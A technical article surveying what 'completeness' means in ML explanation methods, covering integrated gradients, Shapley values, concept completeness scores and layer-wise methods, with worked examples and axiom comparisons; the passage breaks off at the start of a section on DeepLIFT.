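# Completeness in Attribution and Concept-Based Explanations: What It Guarantees and What It Misses

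## What it means to call an explanation complete

Researchers use the word "complete" for two different properties of the many methods that try to explain why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. One is that the scores an explanation gives to the parts of an input add up to the model's output, or to a change in that output. The other is that a short list of concepts that people can understand carries enough information to recover the model's prediction.

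In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for picking those reasons. It compares the applicant's score with the score of a reference profile that the bank would approve, groups related data into factors such as credit history, and divides the gap between the two scores among the factors. The factors with the largest shares go into the notice. In an invented example, a higher score means default is more likely, the applicant scores 1.4 and the reference profile scores −0.6. If the procedure assigns 1.1 to credit history, 0.7 to existing debts and 0.2 to income, the shares add up to the whole gap of 2.0, so the division is complete in the arithmetic sense.

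Suppose the model is a neural network, and an analyst finds patterns in its internal computation for "overstretched", "short credit record" and "recent missed payment". For each of several thousand applicants, the analyst records how strongly each pattern is present and tries to reproduce the network's decision from those three numbers alone. If this works nearly as well as running the network, the three concepts are complete in the informational sense. Otherwise, the decisions depend on something the three concepts don't capture.

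An explanation that passes one test may still fail the other. The factors' shares can add up to 2.0 even if nobody understands the factors, and three concepts can be enough to account for the decisions even if nobody knows how much each contributed to a given refusal.

### Features, attributions and baselines

A model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a score $f(x)$. The input is a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_d$ called features, such as an applicant's income or the brightness of one pixel. When a classifier chooses among several classes, the usual practice is to explain the score of one class at a time, as the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) does. An attribution is a list of numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, where $\phi_i$ measures how much feature $i$ contributed to the prediction for $x$. A negative $\phi_i$ means that feature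 $i$ lowered the score.

A feature's contribution is measured relative to a baseline, also called the reference, which is an input $x'$ or a distribution of inputs that stands for "nothing present". Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify using a baseline by noting that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For a network that recognizes objects, they suggest an entirely black image. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, leave the choice to the user's knowledge of the subject, guided by the question "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They use all zeros for handwritten digits, because zero is the background of those images. For DNA sequences, they use either the expected frequencies of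 the four letters or an average over shuffled copies of the sequence.

With a baseline in hand, the arithmetic property takes one line:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

An attribution is additively complete when its scores sum to the change in the model's output from a baseline to the input. Because this definition depends on the baseline, one prediction can have several complete attributions that disagree. Sarpong and Commey show this with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, gives each feature one half against the baseline $(0, 0)$. Against the baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1. Both attributions sum to 1, which is the change in output from either baseline.

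Sundararajan and colleagues call additive completeness a sanity check that the method is reasonably comprehensive in its accounting, and they think it matters most when the score is used as a number, as when an insurer uses a model to set premiums. That seems right, but the property is easy to satisfy. In the loan example, giving the entire 2.0 to credit history would also satisfy the equation. For this reason, the well-known methods always add further requirements, for instance that a feature with no influence on the model gets zero and that two interchangeable features get equal shares.

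### Activations, concepts and the prediction head

Concept-based explanations look for concepts in a neural network's activations, the numbers that a layer produces for a given input. Choosing a layer splits the network into an early part $\Phi$, which turns the input into activations, and a prediction head $h$, which turns the activations into the output, so that $f(x) = h(\Phi(x))$. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) use this split in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. Following earlier work, they choose the layer by starting next to the output and moving back until the user is satisfied. Layers near the output encode more abstract concepts, over larger areas of the input, than earlier layers do.

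A concept is a property of inputs that people can understand, such as "striped", and researchers usually represent it as a direction in activation space. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes the standard method, which trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of inputs that show the concept from those of inputs that don't. The concept vector $c$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. An input's concept score is the inner product of its activations with $c$, which is large when the activations point the same way as $c$.

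In networks that process an input piece by piece, each piece gets its own concept score. One layer of the image network VGG-16 holds 512 numbers for each of 49 overlapping patches of the picture, so concept scores can show whether and where stripes appear. Other methods look for directions without labeled examples and leave people to name them. In a classifier of film reviews, Yeh and colleagues found a direction that most readers would call harsh criticism. Its closest matches included phrases such as "poorly constructed" and "wasting my time", and its frequent words included "worst" and "awful".

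*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka, and colleagues, 2026) avoids the imprecision of equating a concept with a direction. It defines a concept as a function that maps an input to a number between 0 and 1, and it treats whatever an analyst reads from the activations as an estimate of that function. For example, whether a photograph shows stripes depends only on the photograph, but a direction that people have labeled "striped" may also respond to the grass that zebras stand on.

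An analyst can find several concepts that are mildly related to a model's output and still miss the main one. The concept completeness score, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses this by measuring the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that the concept scores alone can recover. The score can be partial, and it describes a set of concepts over a collection of inputs, whereas the additive equation concerns one prediction and either holds or doesn't, up to rounding.

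This property is also easy to satisfy on its own. If a set has as many independent directions as the layer has dimensions, the activations can be recovered exactly from their inner products with those directions, so the set is complete even if no person can interpret any direction in it. Yeh and colleagues therefore add a second objective to their search for concepts, which favors directions whose closest examples resemble one another and penalizes directions that duplicate each other.

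### Where the two ideas came from

The requirement that shares add up to a total predates its use in machine learning. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley studied how to divide the joint payoff of a cooperative game among its players, and he required, among other things, that the shares add up to the whole payoff. The same idea applies to a model if the features are the players and the change in the prediction is the payoff. Sarpong and Commey trace this step to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who explained single classifications by contributions that sum to the difference between the expected output and the actual one. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) then brought six existing methods under one definition and singled out Shapley's solution, in which a feature's share is its average effect over all the orders in which the features could be added.

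Economists arrived at the same requirement when dividing the cost of a joint project among its participants. A function gives the total cost for any combination of the participants' demands, and each participant is billed a share. The bills must add up to the total, or part of the project goes unpaid. Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients corresponds to Aumann-Shapley, a cost-sharing rule from 1974, with the baseline fixed at zero demand.

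Concept completeness is based on the statistical idea of a sufficient statistic. A summary of some data is a sufficient statistic for an unknown quantity when the rest of the data gives no further information about that quantity. For example, the number of heads in a hundred tosses is enough to estimate a coin's bias, and the order of the tosses is irrelevant. Yeh and colleagues apply this idea to concept scores. The scores are sufficient if some function can turn them back into activations from which the prediction head produces roughly the original output.

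### One property under several names

Anyone who reads across this literature will meet additive completeness under at least five names.

| Name | Where it comes from | What has to add up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | Shapley's game theory | The players' shares equal the payoff of the full group |
| Completeness | Sundararajan and colleagues | The attributions equal $f(x) - f(x')$ |
| Local accuracy | Lundberg and Lee | A base value plus the attributions equals $f(x)$ |
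| Summation-to-delta | Shrikumar and colleagues | The contributions equal the output's difference from its reference value |
| Conservation | Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output back through the network | The total is the same at every layer |

Efficiency, completeness, local accuracy and summation-to-delta are the same equation with its terms rearranged. For local accuracy, the base value in Lundberg and Lee's own method is the average prediction, which is what one would predict without knowing any of the features. Conservation is stricter because the total must stay the same at every layer as relevance is passed back through the network. Sarpong and Commey point out that this guarantees the right sum at the input, but that the right sum at the input doesn't generally imply conservation at every layer. Relevance propagation also conserves the output $f(x)$ itself,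 with no baseline subtracted. Lundberg and Lee interpret this as an implicit baseline that sets the reference activation of every neuron to zero.

Papers still commonly present completeness as an advantage of new methods. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which extends integrated gradients to features that influence one another, proves the completeness equation for its method and then measures how far the computed attributions deviate from it. Some gap is unavoidable because a computer has to approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. The paper reports the attributions without rescaling them to force the right total.

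### Other uses of the word

"Complete" has two or three other meanings, which cause confusion because they appear in the same papers. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, call a ranking of features complete if, for any two features, it ranks one above the other. They distinguish this from the additive sense in a footnote. The two senses are independent. In the $x_1 x_2$ example with baseline $(0, 0)$, the attributions satisfy additive completeness but tie the two features, so they don't give a complete ranking.

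Their main theorem covers only the ranking sense. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be complete, faithful to each trained model and stable across retraining. The proof considers two correlated features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio in lending data. Retraining with a different random seed can swap which of them matters more, so a fixed ranking that places one above the other must be wrong about one of the two models. The theorem doesn't rule out additive completeness, because each model's attributions can still sum to the required total.

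*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for language models that mark the passages behind their answers, scores a marked passage in two ways. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability after deleting the passage, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything except the passage, so, despite the name, a low value is good. On film reviews, the words that the LIME method ranked highest had average scores of 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency over selections of several lengths, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for randomly ranked words.

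Neither test involves a sum, so neither is closely related to additive completeness. Sufficiency does resemble concept completeness, but the text test runs the unchanged model on the shortened input, whereas the concept completeness score depends on a newly trained function that maps concept scores back to activations. The two are becoming easier to confuse now that researchers apply the text tests to concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studies models that predict through a layer of named concepts. It keeps only the few concepts that contributed most to each prediction and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Concepts that pass this check are sufficient for individual predictions, and the set may differ from one prediction to the next.

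Some authors use "completeness" to mean faithfulness, the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects how the model behaves on a given input. Shanklin and colleagues note this usage and prove that two tests of faithfulness, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A claim that an explanation is complete in this sense is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test the author had in mind.

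### Where the views part

The two main meanings lead to several views of explanation. On the additive view, a good explanation divides the change in the output among the input features with nothing left over. Integrated gradients and Shapley values do this in one step, while DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues) and relevance propagation do it layer by layer. On the concept view, a good explanation names enough concepts to recover the prediction. Kůr and colleagues combine the two views by giving each concept a contribution and asking when the contributions and a baseline sum to the output. Researchers who trace the computation of language models as graphs make the account complete by adding error nodes, which stand for whatever the interpretable parts of the graph fail to capture.

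These views conflict over what a user can justifiably conclude from completeness, as the refused applicant's case shows. Credit history received 1.1 of the 2.0, but would repairing it lower the score by 1.1, or at all? Would credit history still come first if the bank had measured the gap from the average applicant instead of an approved profile, and is there a fact about which comparison is correct? If "overstretched", "short credit record" and "recent missed payment" together recover nearly every decision, does the network compute with those three concepts, or do they only correlate with what it does compute with?

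## Attributions that add up to the change in output: integrated gradients and Shapley values

The strongest argument for additive completeness comes from the insurance example of Sundararajan and colleagues. If an insurer's model raises a customer's premium from $600 to $900, the customer can reasonably ask what the extra $300 is for. An explanation that covers only $220 of it leaves the customer paying $80 for no stated reason.

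Completeness also gives each attribution a unit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, argue that it "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign" of attributions. An attribution of 0.3 means that the feature contributed 0.3 to the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues rely on this when they explain a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. For one molecule, pairs of atoms joined by a bond account for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%. Because the attributions are complete, the individual atoms must account for the remaining 57%, which could not be calculated from scores that only rank the features.

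### From the gradient to integrated gradients

For a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$, the coefficients give the attributions directly. Relative to a baseline $x'$, feature $i$ contributes $w_i(x_i - x_i')$, and these contributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. A neural network has no fixed coefficients, but its gradient gives the slopes $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measure how fast the output changes with each feature. The obvious first attempt is to multiply each feature's change from the baseline by its slope at the input.

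Sundararajan and colleagues show why this fails with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. So $f$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and $x$ must be responsible for the whole rise because it is the only feature. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the slope there is 0 and so is the attribution. This breaks an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity, which says that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero attribution.

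Integrated gradients takes the slope at every point on the way from the baseline to the input, instead of only at the end. The straight line between them is $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. A feature's attribution is its change multiplied by its average slope along the line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

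In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half, so the average slope is one half. Since $x$ changed by 2, its attribution is 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

The proof that the attributions always add up is short. As $\alpha$ increases, each feature moves at the constant speed $x_i - x_i'$, so by the chain rule the output changes at the rate

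$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f(\gamma(\alpha)) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (x_i - x_i')\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(\alpha)).$$

We now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes $f(\gamma(1)) - f(\gamma(0)) = f(x) - f(x')$. The right side becomes the sum of the $d$ integrals $\mathrm{IG}_1, \dots, \mathrm{IG}_d$.

The fundamental theorem of calculus has conditions, and networks with ReLU don't obviously meet them, because their slopes jump. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that the network is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) points out that this isn't enough. Cantor's staircase function climbs continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0 instead of 1. The paper proves the result for functions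 that are Lipschitz continuous, meaning their steepness is limited, and that have a gradient at almost every point of the line.

The gradient may not exist along the line from baseline to input. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the two features are tied along the whole line, so integrated gradients is undefined, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note. Software that computes gradients picks a slope at such ties by convention. The attributions still add up to 1 in this example, but the convention determines how that total is divided between the features.

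### Computing the integral and checking the sum

Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x_i') \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral in integrated gradients to within 5%. For a translation network, which is highly nonlinear, the paper uses 100 to 1,000 steps.

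Completeness provides a way to check the approximation. Two runs of the network give $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ exactly, so any gap between their difference and the computed total is approximation error. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend raising $m$ until the gap is small. In the ReLU example, five steps evaluate the slope at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the total is $2 \times 2/5 = 0.8$, which is 0.2 below the true difference of 1. With 25 steps, the total is 0.96.

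A small gap doesn't guarantee accurate attributions, because errors in individual attributions can cancel. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. The output is 0 at both points, and the exact attributions are 1 and −1. A single-step computation that uses only the slopes at the input returns 2 and −2. Both attributions are twice too large, but the gap is exactly 0. Repeating the computation with twice as many steps and comparing the individual attributions would reveal the error, because they would change to 1.5 and −1.5.

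### Shapley values

Shapley's approach starts from a cooperative game instead of a gradient. The game assigns a worth $v(S)$ to every group $S$ of players, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) gives an example with three players, who earn 1, 2 and 4 when they work alone. Players 1 and 2 together earn 3, players 1 and 3 earn 5, players 2 and 3 earn 7, and all three earn 8. One plausible measure of a player's importance is the average worth of the groups that include the player, which gives 4.25, 5 and 6. These values may be fine as a ranking, but they can't be used to divide the full group's earnings, because they add up to 15.25, almost twice what the group earned.

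Shapley's rule adds the players one at a time and credits each with the increase in worth at the moment of joining. If they join in the order 1, 2, 3, the credits are $1$, $3 - 1 = 2$ and $8 - 3 = 5$. These total 8 because each intermediate worth appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes, and it does so for any order. The individual credits do depend on the order: player 3 gets 5 by joining last and 4 by joining first. So the Shapley value averages the credits over all $d!$ orders:

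$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{\pi} \big[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \big],$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. In the example, the Shapley values are 1, 2.5 and 4.5. The credits in every order total 8, so the averages must total 8 as well. Many textbooks and papers collect the orders in which the same group $S$ comes before $i$, which gives the equivalent formula

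$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all players.

When the game is a model, the players are its features, and $v(S)$ is the change in output when the features in $S$ take their actual values and the rest stay at the baseline. The full group is then worth $f(x) - f(x')$, and the telescoping sum is additive completeness. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, uses a different game, in which $v(S)$ depends on the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$. Since that expectation is hard to compute, a common shortcut fills in the absent features with values from the data as if features were independent. According to Sarpong and Commey, the shortcut matches the conditional expectation only when the features are independent.

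The exact calculation needs the worth of all $2^d$ groups, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond 20 features. One way around this is to average over a random sample of orders. Another is Kernel SHAP, in which Lundberg and Lee switch random groups of features on and off and fit a linear model

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i$$

to the outputs, where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. They prove that one particular weighting of the groups makes this regression return the Shapley values when it includes every group. The weighting favors groups that are nearly empty or nearly full, and it gives infinite weight to the empty group and the full group. LIME fits a linear model of the same form, but its designers chose the weights by judgment, so its scores need not add up.

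Both shortcuts preserve the sum. Against a fixed baseline, the contributions in each sampled order add up to the change in output, and the infinite weights in Kernel SHAP force the regression to match the output exactly with no features present and with all of them present. An estimate from one random order therefore has the right sum even if its scores are far from the Shapley values. In the three-player game, the order 1, 2, 3 alone gives 1, 2 and 5. Checking the sum helps with integrated gradients, but here it can't show whether the sample was large enough. For that, an analyst has to see how much the scores vary from one sample to another.

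### Two complete answers to one question

Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. The output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, the features are $\alpha$ and $3\alpha$, so $x_1$ is always the smaller one. The output therefore has slope 1 in $x_1$ and slope 0 in $x_2$ along the whole path, and integrated gradients gives $(1, 0)$.

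The Shapley values average over the two orders in which the inputs can be raised. Raising $x_1$ first leaves the output at $\min(1, 0) = 0$, and then raising $x_2$ brings it to 1, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. In the opposite order, $x_1$ gets all the credit, so the average is $(1/2, 1/2)$. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give complete attributions here, and Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

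That seems fair, because the answers measure different things. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are amounts of two ingredients that a recipe needs in equal parts, integrated gradients credits only the scarce one, because a little more of it would have raised the output at every stage of a proportional build-up. Shapley values credit both, because neither is useful without the other. They depend only on the outputs at the four corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1,3)$, where the two features are interchangeable, so they would stay the same if $x_2$ were 300. Integrated gradients depends only on the function's gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

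The two methods can disagree more than this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider $x_1^{100}x_2$ at $(2, 2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. The Shapley values split the output equally, because setting either feature to 0 makes the output 0. Integrated gradients divides it in proportion to the exponents, giving $x_1$ a share of 100/101 and $x_2$ a share of 1/101. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, but someone who wants to know the effect of returning one feature to its baseline might well prefer it.

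### What one equation leaves open

Completeness is a single equation, so for a 100-by-100 grayscale image with one feature per pixel, it leaves 9,999 of the 10,000 attributions free. The simplest way to satisfy it is to give each of the $d$ features the same share, $(f(x) - f(x'))/d$. This equal split is complete for every model, input and baseline, and computing it takes two runs of the model, but it doesn't show which features matter. If a loan application included an application number that the model ignores, that number would get as much credit as the applicant's income.

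The literature on attributions has a standard list of further axioms, and the equal split is a good test of what each one adds.

| Axiom | Requirement | Does the equal split satisfy it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | The attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ | Yes |
| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution | Yes |
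| Dummy | A feature that the function doesn't depend on gets zero | No |
| Linearity | The attributions for $af_1 + bf_2$ are $a$ times those for $f_1$ plus $b$ times those for $f_2$ | Yes |
| Symmetry | Two features that the function treats interchangeably get equal attributions if they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions | Yes |

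The equal split fails only the dummy axiom, so dummy is the axiom on this list that ties credit to the features the model uses. The other axioms still rule out real defects. With linearity, a bank that averages two models' scores can average their attributions too. Without implementation invariance, attributions could depend on which parameters a training run ends with, since two runs can end with different parameters that compute the same function. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom because gradients depend only on the function. DeepLIFT and relevance propagation don't satisfy it.

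Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) show in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that completeness implies sensitivity only under an extra condition. Sundararajan and colleagues state the implication without this condition, and Sarpong and Commey repeat it. If only income differs from the baseline, a method could assign the entire change to age and be complete without being sensitive. Integrated gradients avoids this because it multiplies each average slope by $x_i - x_i'$, which is zero for a feature that didn't change.

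### When the axioms single out one method

Shapley proved that his value is the only rule that satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity on all games with a given set of players. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which starts with games in which a group is worth 1 if it includes every member of some set $T$, and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives nothing to players outside $T$, symmetry gives equal shares to the members of $T$, and completeness makes each share $1/|T|$. Every game is a weighted sum of these simple games in exactly one way, so linearity determines the shares in every other game. The min example is one of the simple games, with both features in $T$, so the axioms give $(1/2, 1/2)$.

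Lundberg and Lee reach the same value from three properties. The attributions must add up to the change in output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every group of features (consistency). These properties give a unique answer only for a given game, and each way of handling absent features defines a different game. Gevaert and Saeys note that methods satisfying the same axioms can still contradict each other in practice.

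Integrated gradients satisfies axioms with the same names but gives $(1, 0)$ in the min example. This is consistent with Shapley's theorem because the two symmetry axioms apply to different objects. Shapley's symmetry axiom applies to the two players because they are interchangeable in the game. The axiom in the table applies to interchangeable features of the function only if their values are equal, and here the values are 1 and 3.

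The uniqueness claim for integrated gradients involves a larger family, the path methods. These replace the straight line with any curve $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(\alpha))\, \frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

The proof of completeness works for every such curve. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ and a curve from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The attribution of $x_1$ is the area under the curve, and the attribution of $x_2$ is the area above it. The two areas fill the unit square, so the attributions sum to 1 for any such curve. The diagonal splits the square in half, while a path along the bottom edge and up the right side gives everything to $x_2$. Shapley values against a fixed baseline can also be described with paths, because each order of the features corresponds to a path along the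 edges, and the Shapley value is the average of the attributions over these paths.

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims that are false as stated. They claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry.

The claim about path methods relied on a theorem that Eric Friedman proved in 2004 for sharing costs, where the total cost never falls when someone demands more and nobody's bill is negative. Neither condition necessarily holds for neural networks. Lundstrom and colleagues show that Friedman's theorem covers only averages of monotone paths, on which each feature moves in one direction, and that other paths also satisfy the four axioms. For example, suppose the path for $x_1x_2$ first goes once around the unit square, from $(0,0)$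 through $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ back to $(0,0)$, and then goes through $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The attributions are −1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. They add up to 1, but the negative score makes no sense, since raising $x_1$ never lowers this function on the square, and no average of monotone paths can produce it.

Lerma and Lucas found the counterexample to the claim about symmetry. The axiom constrains the path only when two features have the same starting value and the same final value. Their rule uses the straight line in that case and adds a bend in the others, so it satisfies the axiom without being integrated gradients. They admit that the rule is artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line for it. Still, the axiom doesn't constrain the path for most real inputs. In the min example, the features end at 1 and 3, so a rule can raise $x_1$ first and $x_2$ second, which gives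 $(0, 1)$, the reverse of the integrated gradients attribution.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim about paths by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity: if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input, no attribution may be negative. Together with completeness, dummy and linearity, this leaves exactly the averages of monotone paths. Shapley values and integrated gradients both belong to that class. In 2023 Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then gave four ways to single out integrated gradients:

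- Among methods that use a single monotone path, it is the only one that satisfies symmetry and doesn't depend on units. If someone converts a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusts the model to match, the attributions must stay the same. This forces the path to have the same shape for every baseline and input, up to stretching. One such path goes from all zeros to all ones, where all features start equal and end equal, so symmetry makes it a straight line, and every other path must then be straight as well.
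- It is the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, independence from units, and proportionality. Proportionality means that if the output depends only on the sum of the features, then with a zero baseline their attributions are proportional to their values. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients divides the output of 64 into 16 and 48, while the Shapley values are 19 and 45.
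- For smooth functions, it is the only method that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and a rule about steepness. If the output is at least as steep in income as in age everywhere between the baseline and the input, then income must get at least as much credit per unit of change as age does. For networks with ReLU, the theorem needs either a modified version of this rule or non-decreasing positivity.
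- For smooth functions, it is also the only method that divides products such as $x_1^{100}x_2$ in proportion to the exponents and extends to other functions by polynomial approximation.

These theorems correct the mathematics, but each is only as convincing as the axiom it adds. Anyone who thinks the two factors in a product deserve equal credit will reject the rule about exponents, and so the theorem that depends on it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for dividing returns among investors than for explaining a model. They also doubt that a single best method exists, since economists have shown that no way of sharing costs has every desirable property. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey still repeats the claim that the 2017 axioms single out the straight line, without mentioning the counterexamples, so readers are likely to keep encountering it.

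### Variants and hybrids

Many researchers have modified integrated gradients, for instance to make its maps less noisy. A different path preserves the sum, but a different weighting of the points on the path usually doesn't. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) gives the condition. If a method multiplies the slopes at position $\alpha$ by a weight $g(\alpha)$, the attributions sum to

$$\int_0^1 g(\alpha)\, \frac{d}{d\alpha} f(\gamma(\alpha))\, d\alpha,$$

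which equals $f(x) - f(x')$ if the weight is 1 wherever the output changes, but not in general. In the ReLU example, the weight $g(\alpha) = 2\alpha$ averages 1 over the path, yet the total drops from 1 to 0.5, because the output rises only on the first half of the path, where the weights are small.

*Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) moves from the baseline to the input along the edges of a graph, which may offer several routes. The attributions along each route are complete, but the method sums them over all routes instead of averaging, so the total is complete only when there is a single route. *Causal Integrated Gradients* keeps completeness but gives up one of the other axioms, and satisfies some of the rest only under extra conditions on the user-supplied causal graph.

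Two methods from 2026 combine Shapley's averaging over groups with the integration of slopes. *GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) considers every group of other features that a feature might join, as Shapley does. For each group, it integrates the feature's slope along a line on which the feature and the group's members rise together. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, $x_1$ is credited with 0 when it rises alone and one half when it rises with $x_2$, because the other half of that increase belongs to $x_2$. The average is one quarter. The same holds for $x_2$, so the attributions add up to one half, although the output changes by 1.

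Fanale proves that, if all groups get their normal Shapley weights, the sum is exact when the model is affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant. It generally falls short when features interact. For a multilinear model, in which features may multiply each other but none is squared or raised to a higher power, the shortfall can be calculated exactly because the method counts an interaction among $k$ features at $1/k$ of its true size. In a test function with three features, the output rises by 11, of which 5 comes from interactions between pairs, and the attributions sum to 8.5. There is no exact formula for other models, which include most deep networks. The practical version of GRALIS also gives more weight to groups that keep the input close to the baseline, which creates a further gap. On images of breast tissue, the sum of its attributions differed from the change in output by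 about 0.40.

*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) combines the two methods. It divides each feature's move from the baseline to the input into small steps, computes Shapley values with each step as a player, and adds up each feature's values. Since Shapley values are complete, the attributions sum exactly to the change in output for any number of steps. With one step per feature, the method gives ordinary Shapley values, and as the steps get finer, it approaches integrated gradients. In the min example, one step per feature gives $(1/2, 1/2)$, two steps give $(2/3, 1/3)$, and the limit is $(1, 0)$.

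The resolution can change what a user learns. On a set of German credit applications, Belahcen and Mussard found that taking account of the path changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases. On heart-disease data, ordinary Shapley values gave a cholesterol feature a positive attribution, while their method gave it a negative one. They describe this as correcting a sign error, which assumes that the division with finer steps is the right one. Completeness can't show which division is right, because both sets of attributions add up to the same change.

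## Passing the total back layer by layer: DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

Integrated gradients and Shapley values depend only on the function a network computes. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation also use the network's internal steps. They divide the output among the neurons of the last hidden layer, then divide each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and continue down to the input. If every step preserves the total, the input scores add up to the output.

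This takes a single backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needs dozens or hundreds of gradient computations. It also gives a complete attribution at every intermediate layer, so *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stops the pass at the attention heads, which combine information from different words, and uses the scores there to measure how much each head contributed.

### DeepLIFT

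DeepLIFT first runs the network on the reference input and records every neuron's activation. A neuron $t$ with reference activation $t^0$ then has a difference from reference $\Delta t = t - t^0$. If neurons $x_1, \dots, x_n$ feed $t$, their contributions must satisfy summation-to-delta:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t.$$

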